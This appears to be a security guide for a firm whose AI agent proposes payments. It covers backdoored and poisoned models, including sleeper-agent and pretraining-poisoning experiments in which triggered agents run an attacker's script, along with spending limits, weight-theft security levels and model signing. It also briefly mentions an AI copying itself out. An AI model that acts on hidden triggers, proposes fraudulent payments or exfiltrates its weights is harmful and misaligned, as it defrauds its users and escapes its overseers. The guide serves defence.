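In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret backdoor key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

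The paper defines "undetectable" in two strengths, according to what the person looking for the backdoor has to work with:

- Black-box undetectability covers someone who can only send inputs and read outputs. No efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, unless the searcher has the key.
- White-box undetectability covers someone who has the complete model, including its weights. No efficient method can tell it apart from one that came out of honest training.

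The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier responds differently only to inputs that carry the equivalent of a valid signature, so finding one by trial without the key is as hard as forging a signature. A firm that caught several malicious inputs still could not use them to produce new ones. Goldwasser et al. also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

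The white-box results are stronger but apply only to two simple kinds of model, one that uses Random Fourier Features and one that is a neural network with a single hidden layer and random weights. Each proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem cannot be solved efficiently. The attacker trains the model as instructed, on the correct data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

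Customers who buy inference are in the black-box position, since they can only send inputs and read outputs. The proofs concern classifiers and don't by themselves establish that the same is possible for a language model that writes text and proposes payments. But an intruder who controls a provider's serving software doesn't need to alter the weights. Code around the model could check for the secret input, and from outside this would look the same as altered weights.

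Goldwasser and colleagues also examine a countermeasure that doesn't require finding the backdoor. It adds random noise to each input to mask the attacker's small change. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large that change can be, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it. The method is also poorly suited to invoices, because noise in an amount or account number would ruin the payment.

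### Experiments on language models

The evidence for language models comes from experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and found that they survived later safety training on clean data, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Their method is close to what an intruder at a provider could do, since it requires access to the model after its main training.

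An outsider without such access would have to tamper with the model through its training data. Language models first learn from a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, during pretraining. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and use tools. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the body of text grows, so doubling the training data does not halve the danger. The behaviours tested were simpler than an agent's actions, which left open whether poisoned web text could make an agent do something harmful.

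Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text mixed with malicious documents, which made up at most 0.1% of the total. All later training used clean data. The attack succeeded if the finished agent responded to a trigger by issuing a command to download and run a script from an address the attacker controlled.

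They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request could supply in the course of ordinary work. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

| Model size | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
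|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

By the same formula as before, an independent chance of about 8% on each run would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure over 32 runs, so the figure does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger nine times in ten. An 8% chance may well be enough for an attacker, because a deployed agent can encounter the same trigger many times.

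Without the trigger, the poisoned models showed almost no sign of the backdoor. They never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Their general ability was also unchanged, with an average benchmark score of 58.5% at the largest size against 58.3% for clean models. Later training hardly weakened the backdoor. The file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after the first stage of that training and 92.7% at the end. File paths that never appeared in the malicious documents also triggered the backdoor about as often as those that did.

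There is less evidence for smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 malicious documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run with the rare string as trigger, so it should be compared with the 20.0% from a run with the same trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned. A run with 20 times as many malicious documents had a lower rate, 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

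These experiments differ from the payments firm's situation in several ways. The largest model tested was far smaller than those commercial providers serve. Success rose with size across the three models, and Hu and colleagues expect larger ones to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested that. They planted one fixed command and did not try to plant behaviour that adapts to its surroundings, such as choosing an amount just below a limit. Some developers also add a stage of training on high-quality text, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

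Still, the experiments show that clean later training or a good benchmark score cannot be relied on to expose a poisoned model. A governance layer's job is to check or confine an agent's actions before they take effect, which the researchers consider a more practical defence than filtering the training data. The payments agent would be a hard target for this attack because it has no tool for running commands, so nothing would act on a proposal to run one.

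### How much a limit saves

Suppose an intruder at the provider makes the model propose payments for invoices that no supplier sent, each for 9,400 euros to a supplier on the approved list. Each payment is below the 10,000 euro limit, and the layer allows five in a day, totaling 47,000 euros. It refuses a sixth because that would bring the total to 56,400 euros, above the daily limit of 50,000. The intruder could use up the remaining 3,000 euros with a smaller payment, but the day's loss cannot exceed the daily limit.

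The rule protects the firm even if the firm doesn't know that the model has changed. It works against a backdoor, a substituted model, a rewritten system prompt or an honest mistake. PolicyLayer, which sells this kind of software, publishes a similarly structured example that caps each charge at 500 dollars and the daily total at 10,000 dollars. The company concedes that such rules cannot stop attacks nobody wrote a rule for.

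Some rules limit losses much more than others. If a firm requires a person to approve any payment above 5,000 euros, an altered model can still propose ten payments of 5,000 euros, so the possible loss stays at 50,000 euros a day. Allowing only six payments a day without approval lowers it to 30,000 euros. Microsoft's toolkit can cap the number of tool calls, which is a rough version of this limit.

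A limit per supplier works better against theft, because a thief needs an accomplice among the approved suppliers. If the layer caps payments to each supplier at 10,000 euros a day, a thief with one accomplice can take that much a day instead of 50,000. An intruder who only wants to cause trouble could still split the full 50,000 among several honest suppliers.

The firm could also refuse any payment that does not match an unpaid invoice in its own records. This would stop all five false payments, provided that something other than the model enters the invoices. If the model enters them, an altered model can invent an invoice to match each false payment.

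A daily limit controls only how fast money leaves. A patient intruder could have the model propose one false payment of 9,400 euros a week, which would never come near the limit but would cost the firm 488,800 euros in a year. The firm can end such a loss by comparing payments with goods received. If it does this every four weeks, it loses at most 37,600 euros before it has a chance to notice. It should use the bank's statements for this, because the toolkit's log records which payments the layer allowed, not whether they went through.

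All these figures hold only if the layer is working. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent with no policies loaded is allowed to do anything, and the dashboard can still show it as governed. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that refuses any action no rule expressly permits. The firm can test its set-up in a minute by having the agent propose a payment of 10,001 euros to a dummy supplier on the approved list.

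### Prompts and weights

There is no comparable limit for information that has already reached the provider. An intruder who reads prompts there does not act on the firm's systems, so the governance layer has no action to refuse. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, a single intrusion could expose about 400 of this firm's invoices, and the firm could not undo the exposure.

Better logging on the customer's side doesn't close this gap. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, tests his own product, which compares every real change an agent makes with the entries in a tamper-evident log. He reports that it caught every mismatch in his tests, but he excludes theft by reading from its scope because reading creates no mismatch. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to copying on someone else's machines.

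The firm can, however, limit what it sends. If the agent may look up any supplier, a compromised provider could use an altered model to request all 2,000 supplier records, one after another, without waiting for invoices to arrive. The firm's own software would send each result to the provider in its next request. Every lookup would be permitted. A rule that allows a lookup only for the supplier named on the current invoice would reduce this to 20 records a day. The gateway can also remove data the model doesn't need, such as bank account numbers, which the firm's payment code can fill in afterwards from its own supplier list.

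Weight theft takes place entirely at the provider, and no setting in the customer's governance layer affects it. The layer helps only if the thief uses the stolen model to prepare a misleading invoice for this firm, because the daily limit also applies to the resulting payments. The layer doesn't protect the thief's other targets or the developer.

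## Judging how well a provider guards its weights against theft

The payments firm cannot stop somebody from copying the weights at its provider, but it can choose a provider that guards them well. To do so, it needs to be able to tell whether a provider actually has the protections its web page claims. How much effort the firm should put into checking depends on how much a theft would harm it.

### What a thief can do with a copy

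Stealing the weights doesn't change the payments agent's answers, but it lets the thief test invoices privately on their own machines to find one whose wording misleads the model. Without the weights, the thief would have to send trial invoices through the provider's service, where the provider can log them and close the account.

Trials on stolen weights are also cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates the computing cost of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 100,000 trial invoices of 2,000 tokens each would cost under 1,000 dollars, and neither the firm nor its provider would see any of them. The thief also learns more from each trial, because the provider's service returns little besides text, whereas someone with the weights can calculate how a small change in the invoice would shift the probability of a particular payment.

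The finished invoice is more likely to mislead the served model too if the thief's set-up closely matches the live one. If the provider still serves the stolen version and gives it the same text, both copies will calculate almost the same probabilities, and the invoice should work about as often on both. But the thief probably doesn't know the firm's standing instructions or tool definitions, and the provider may add its own instructions or filters. An invoice tuned to one exact prompt could then fail, so a careful thief would look for wording that works with many plausible prompts. The copy also becomes less useful for this once the provider moves its customers to a newly trained model.

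A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says many of them are in the weights and warns that a thief could strip them out and redistribute the model at scale. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes such guardrails as "trivial to remove" from models whose weights anyone can download, and the same is true of a stolen copy. The provider's other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning users, run on its own servers and don't cover a stolen copy. Criminals could then have the model write convincing false invoices without refusing, and send them to firms that have never dealt with the provider.

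A customer has more to lose from weight theft if its provider has trained a customised model on the customer's records. A thief who copies that model may be able to recover some of the records, because models can reproduce parts of their training text. The payments firm uses the standard model, so it does not face this risk.

### Five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These include exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee, tapping a cable and taking over a data centre by military force. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real organisations.

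RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind an operation. The experts scored how feasible each method would be for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each class has a matching security level, and a protective measure first appears at the level for the weakest class that could use the method it guards against.

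| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, software that prevents bulk copying, two approvals for sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data |
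| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, whom RAND regards as one of the biggest remaining risks at SL2. At SL3, even staff authorised to work with the model normally can't read the full weights, because they must use software that returns only limited results. The few with direct access work on an isolated network. RAND suggests limiting direct access to at most 50 people and the ability to copy the weights to at most 20.

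SL4 moves the most critical protections from software into hardware, on the assumption that a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. One such protection is confidential computing, which keeps the weights inside a protected area of the chip while the model runs. The number of independent layers of defence also rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer is supposed to hold even if all the others fail. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

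RAND presents these levels as a guide for security teams and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a provider can't simply get certified at one. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for neglect in another. For example, encrypting the weights well achieves little if an engineer keeps a second, unprotected copy.

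For a customer, the scale's biggest limitation is that it covers only theft and imitation. RAND left out poisoned training data and attacks that alter a model or interrupt the service. Some of the same measures, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive code, would also make tampering harder. But the levels don't cover an intruder who changes the weights without copying them, so a buyer has to ask about tampering separately.

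### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level into specific requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to a billion dollars. Their first draft, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

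The design places the weights in a Weight Enclave, a group of machines in a single building that connects to the developer's other systems only through controlled links. Everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and inference, happens inside it. Four of the controls show how the enclave is meant to work:

- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap is there to make theft of the weights impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt.
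- Only tested and signed code may run. Staff can't write and run code interactively inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.
- Two people must authorise any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five staff clearances. A developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.
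- Two people with that clearance must be present in the secure area at all times, and they escort everybody else. If a transfer is too large for the capped connection, staff carry it out on encrypted physical media.

This draft would not protect the model that the payments firm uses. It covers development, training and a developer's internal use, and forbids any connection to outside networks, so a model that answers customers over the internet cannot comply with it. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If a provider says it is working towards SL5, the firm should ask which models it means, because it may mean an unreleased research model and not the one that reads the firm's invoices.

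The draft leaves some hard problems open. Thiergart and colleagues have not set figures for the bandwidth cap. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help. They treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it to a later version.

Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the contributors. Their involvement shows that the companies know about these controls, but it isn't evidence that either has adopted them.

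### How long a copy takes to leave

A cap on outgoing data works because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending that out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte of weights. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each parameter is cut to 4 bits, which halves the amount to steal. Many large models also consist of sections that process different inputs, and a stolen quarter of such a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the stored weights.

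| Outgoing rate | All weights at 8 bits (1 TB) | All weights at 4 bits (0.5 TB) | A tenth of the size (0.1 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 93 days |
| 12.7 kbit/s | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The right-hand column is better for planning. A provider that quotes two and a half years for its cap may have only three months. Three months is too short if the intruder is a state, because RAND says most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. The last row shows RAND's example for SL4, which allows no more than 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kbit/s.

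A busy public service is hard to run under such a low cap. A token of English text is about four characters, or 32 bits without compression, so 100 kbit/s carries roughly 3,000 tokens a second. If each answer arrives at 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 60 customers at once, while 12.7 kbit/s is enough for about eight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less data, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this control. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

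A provider could run more enclaves, each with its own cap and its own copy of the weights. But an intruder who got into ten of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each. At 100 kbit/s per enclave, copying the full terabyte would take 93 days. The firm should therefore ask about the total outbound rate across every site that holds the weights.

The same arithmetic applies to limits on individual staff. RAND suggests that researchers who run their own code on the weights might each get a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with no more than 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need over 83 years to take a terabyte. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months to take 100 gigabytes.

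### What a cap on outgoing data does not stop

Someone who walks out with a storage drive bypasses the connection, and a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The SL5 Standard therefore also requires two people to be present. One of RAND's two storage options for SL5 goes further and requires that any storage device taken out hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

The cap does not protect copies kept elsewhere, such as one that a developer delivers to a cloud operator. Under RAND's SL3 list, no outside service should have access to the weights, which is hard to reconcile with such a delivery. The list also requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to match the developer's own security. A firm that uses an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock therefore needs answers about weight security from both Anthropic and AWS.

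The cap does almost nothing to protect customers' data, because the data is so small. The payments firm makes 15,000 requests a year. If each contains 10 kilobytes of text, a year's requests total 150 megabytes, which an intruder could send out in 3.3 hours even at 100 kbit/s. A signing key would take a fraction of a second. The cap also applies only to outgoing data, so it does not prevent an intruder from sending in altered weights.

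### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company immediately replied to its request for comment.

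The difference between "at" and "just below" matters because SL3 is where protection against insiders begins. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as telling the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta does not say who carried out the assessments or what access they had. A rating based on tests inside the company would deserve much more trust than one based on interviews. newmoney's *Financial Times* points out that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and is not a finding that anybody has stolen their models.

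Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this. According to Gupta, the company acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. Companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses, so this is better evidence than the anonymous sources. Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of security, but it knows much less about its competitors' security than about its own. It says it has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem requires companies and governments to work together.

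A customer who wants more detail can start with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers weight security in an appendix about internal use of its models. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic plans to publish such reports every three to six months and is working towards full outside review of them. Anthropic's policy also names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, but thezvi notes that the company has not committed to meeting those recommendations if its competitors don't.

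OpenAI has given customers less information to judge by. Its assurance after agents broke into its research systems in July did not mention weights, and the company did not immediately answer Reuters in December.

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do "a lot more" and that the government should require it. For now, a customer of either company should assume that a criminal group would struggle to steal the weights but that a determined state could probably do it.

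### The record of known thefts

The public record contains very few thefts. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model had leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's LLaMA appeared online without permission in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of a model known as Miqu. Both models leaked through copies that the developer no longer controlled, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. Meta had sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to early customers.

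In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee that deals with competition from China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and for an account of their defences. The letters reflect concern about possible theft more than evidence of past theft. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known, and that the companies did not immediately respond.

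The short record of known thefts is some evidence that criminals have not succeeded, because a criminal who stole a leading model would probably try to sell it or use it for extortion, and somebody would likely notice. It is much weaker evidence about states, which gain most by keeping a theft secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

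### Distillation is a different problem

News reports often describe models as stolen when nobody has taken any weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another developer's model outputs, which it can collect through ordinary accounts.

Most of the recent accusations concern Chinese companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, said the US government had evidence that Moonshot AI had improperly used American models to build its latest one (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). China rejects claims that its developers have used distillation unfairly. In November two Republican House committee chairmen published a report on Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report cites federal investigations that found developers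 using false accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from, to collect outputs from American systems.

RAND includes distillation in its 38 methods because a successful copy of a model's behaviour can be worth nearly as much as the weights. For a customer, distillation and weight theft differ in almost every practical respect.

| | Weight theft | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Access to a place that holds the weights | Accounts, which may be false |
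| What the attacker ends up with | The same model | A different model that behaves similarly |
| Attacks prepared on the result | Should mostly work on the served model | Less certain to work on it |
| Useful defences | Access control, capped connections, guarded rooms | Monitoring of requests, limits per account |
| What it suggests about the provider | An intruder or insider got past its security | Its checks on accounts or usage were too weak |

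A provider that reports distillation is not reporting a break-in. The distiller doesn't see other customers' prompts, so the firm need not treat the report as a warning about its invoices.

The defences can also affect honest customers. At SL3, RAND recommends that providers watch for requests that look like distillation, partly through human review, and suspend accounts in severe cases. The payments firm sends about 60 requests a day and is unlikely to attract attention. A company that sends millions of similar requests should tell its provider in advance, or the provider may cut off its agents without warning. The provider's staff may also read some of its prompts.

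### What to ask a provider

Each of these questions has an answer that a provider could publish, or at least show to a customer in confidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which security level does the system that serves our model meet? | A dated outside assessment that names the systems covered and the access the assessors had |
| How many people can read all the weights, and how many can copy them? | Figures in a risk report, to compare with the limits of 50 and 20 at SL3 |
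| How long would it take to send out a tenth of the weights at the maximum rate, counting all sites? | A time that an outside tester has confirmed |
| Can one person change the code that handles the weights? | The result of an outside attempt to get round the approval system |
| Has an outside team tried to take the weights, starting with an employee's access? | A dated summary of the attempt, including how far the team got |
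| Has anybody stolen your weights or tried to? | Incident reports, or a published reply to Khanna's letter |
| Do these answers hold for every company that stores the weights? | A separate statement from the cloud operator |
| What would stop or reveal a change to the weights? | Signed model files, or regular comparisons with a protected reference copy |

The question about time is worth asking in that form because developers often keep the size of their models secret, and they can state a time without revealing the size.

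A general security certificate covers very little of what protects weights from theft. For example, the controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services, are just one item in RAND's long list for SL4. A provider that meets FedRAMP High may still let too many people copy the weights.

Some providers will decline to give details, which is not always a bad sign, because RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat important parts of their weight protection as sensitive. The firm can instead ask for the outside assessor's conclusions without the technical description. If the provider can't name an assessor, the firm has only the provider's word and should trust it no more than any other sales claim.

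The payments firm should prioritize the question about changes to the weights, because an altered model can propose false payments at once, whereas a thief with a copy still has to trick the genuine model into proposing them. An SL3 provider with good evidence that nobody has changed its weights would suit this firm better than an SL4 provider without such evidence.

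## Verifying model files with signatures

A customer that receives a model's files can check whether anyone has changed them since the publisher signed them. Suppose the payments firm stops buying inference and runs a downloadable model on its own servers. The model has 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights take up 140 gigabytes, which the publisher has split into 30 files. Five smaller files hold the configuration and the tokenizer. A customer that keeps buying inference doesn't receive these files, but it can ask whether its provider makes the same check each time it loads the model.

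### From 35 files to one signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing a whole model at once in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it covers weights, configuration and tokenizer as one unit. The publisher's software works in four steps:

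1. It computes a digest of each of the 35 files, for instance with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists every file's path next to its digest. For this model the manifest is a few kilobytes long.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's signing key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking it in one small file, which sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

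The customer's software recomputes the digests from its own copy of the model files and compares them with those in the manifest. It also checks that the manifest's signature is valid and comes from the signer the customer expects. If any of these checks fails, the customer should not load the model.

A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that do not belong together. An attacker could pair the new weights with an old, faulty configuration, and all 35 signatures would be valid. Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent this, but the publisher would have to distribute all 140 gigabytes again to correct the configuration. With a manifest, the publisher computes one new digest and signs a few kilobytes.

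### One changed byte

bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, stores 0.5 as the bytes 3F and 00. Changing 3F to BF turns it into −0.5. Suppose an intruder at the model hub makes this change to one parameter in the seventeenth weight file. The file stays the same length, and the model would probably behave as before, so ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the change.

The firm can detect the change at once because the digest it computes for the seventeenth file no longer matches the one in the manifest, while the other 34 still do. The intruder can try to cover the change, but each attempt must then pass another check.

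| What the intruder does | Digests match the manifest | Signature is valid | Signer is the expected one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Also corrects the digest in the manifest | Yes | No | Not established | Refused |
| Also signs the new manifest with their own key | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Signs it with the publisher's key instead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

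The third row shows why the customer has to name the signer in advance. Software that checks only whether a signature is valid would accept the intruder's signature.

Deleting a file also makes verification fail. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a small IBM model, verifying it, deleting its configuration file and verifying it again. The second check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". A firm can repeat this test on a spare copy, and should also try adding a file, because some model files contain code.

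### The customer's procedure

For the payments firm, the work would go in this order:

1. Get the publisher's public key, certificate or signing identity from somewhere other than the page that offers the model, and record it.
2. Install the verification software at a fixed version, and check the digest of that too. The open-source tool comes from PyPI, the same repository that distributed the malicious LiteLLM releases.
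3. Download the model and its signature to a machine that has no access to the bank credentials.
4. Run the check before any program loads the model, because loading can run code that came with it.
5. If the check fails, keep the files, stop the deployment and ask the publisher about it through a known contact. A damaged download is the likeliest cause, but a second download that fails in the same way needs an explanation.
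6. If it succeeds, move the model to storage that the agents' servers can read but not write to, and record the digests somewhere else.

Computing the digests at one gigabyte a second takes about two minutes and twenty seconds, which is short enough for the firm to repeat the check whenever a server starts.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the commands for verifying signatures on models from NGC, NVIDIA's catalogue of AI software. If a check fails, the command returns an error status. The firm's deployment script has to stop when it receives that status, because a script that only logs the error will still deploy the model that failed the check.

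In the first step of the same instructions, the firm downloads NVIDIA's public certificate from the catalogue service that also supplies the model and its signature, so one intruder there could replace all three. The firm can reduce this risk by saving the certificate the first time and asking NVIDIA about any later change. The first copy could itself be false, so the firm should also confirm it by another route, such as through its account manager.

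### Three ways to manage the signing key

OMS works with several kinds of key, and the customer has to trust different parties with each.

The simplest way to sign model files is with a key pair that the publisher uses for years. The customer needs a true copy of the public key and has to trust the publisher to keep the secret key safe. A bare public key includes no information about when to stop accepting it, so if a thief copies the secret key, the publisher has to reach every customer and persuade them to remove the public key.

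A certificate adds a name and an expiry date to the key. A certificate authority, an organisation that confirms who owns a key, usually signs the certificate, and the customer trusts its check. The authority can also publish a notice that a certificate is no longer valid, but this works only if the customer's software looks for such notices. A publisher can sign its own certificate, but then no outsider has confirmed the name, so the certificate gives the customer little more assurance than a bare key.

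With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a publisher doesn't have to keep a signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model. The publisher's training software proves its identity through a login provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. A customer can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

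Google recommends this method as the default, reasoning that the average developer does not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. The method removes the long-lived signing key, but an intruder who takes over the publisher's account or its training workflow can still get a valid certificate and sign model files. The customer also relies on the login provider, the certificate authority and the operator of the log.

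| Method | Whom the customer trusts | What a thief needs | How a customer stops accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key pair | The publisher, and the source of the public key | The secret key | Removes the key by hand |
| Certificate from an authority | The publisher and the authority | The secret key | Its software checks for expiry and revocation |
| Sigstore | The publisher, login provider, authority and log | Control of the account or workflow | Removes the identity, or blocks particular digests |

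The log's main benefit is that misuse of an identity leaves a public record. If a rogue employee signs an altered model in the company's name, anyone can see the entry, but someone at the company has to be looking. The log does not ensure that every user gets exactly the same model, although Google claims it does. A publisher, or someone in control of its account, could sign two versions and send one of them only to the payments firm. Both would appear in the log, and the firm would find out only if someone noticed the extra entry.

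With Sigstore, the firm must specify both the login provider and the exact identity it expects. If it specified only GitHub, it would accept a model signed by any GitHub user. An automated workflow's identity is better than an employee's email address because employees leave.

### Storing, replacing and revoking keys

A publisher that keeps a long-lived key should hold it in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and is designed never to release the key. The OMS software can work with such devices. An intruder who can send requests to the module can still get an altered manifest signed, so the publisher also needs a second person to approve each signing and a record of signatures that someone regularly compares with the list of releases. The machine that requests signatures should be separate from both the training cluster and the hub, so that one break-in doesn't provide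 both an altered model and a valid signature.

Replacing a key on a schedule limits how long an unnoticed theft remains useful. If the publisher changes its key every year and customers accept both the old and new keys for a month after each change, a stolen key works for at most 13 months. The publisher should announce the new key in a message signed with the old one and also through a separate channel, because a thief who had the old key could sign a false announcement. It must then sign its older models again with the new key, which takes little work because the signature is a separate file.

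Revoking a key after a theft is harder, because the customer has to decide what to do about models it has already verified. Signatures made before the theft are genuine, but the thief can backdate new ones. Sigstore's log provides an independent date for each signature. A customer that uses a key without such a log can instead check the digests it recorded when each model arrived. If a model still matches a digest recorded before the theft, the thief cannot have replaced it with a version signed with the stolen key.

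### A stolen Microsoft key, 2023

In 2023 attackers used a stolen key to sign access tokens, which are statements that a particular user has logged in. Microsoft's own checks accepted the attackers as legitimate users and let them read email in its cloud. A manifest signed with a stolen key would pass a customer's check in the same way.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and security experts, published its investigation in 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The attackers belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the board linked to China. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

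Two mistakes made the key far more useful than it should have been. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a replacement contributed to an outage, and it had no automatic process for replacing them. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw, Microsoft's validation software also accepted tokens it signed for business and government accounts. Customers who verify models can repeat the second mistake by accepting any of a publisher's keys for any of its models. The payments firm should record which key or identity may sign the model it runs.

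State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when an alert they had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed access log that, at the time, Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive licences. The board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

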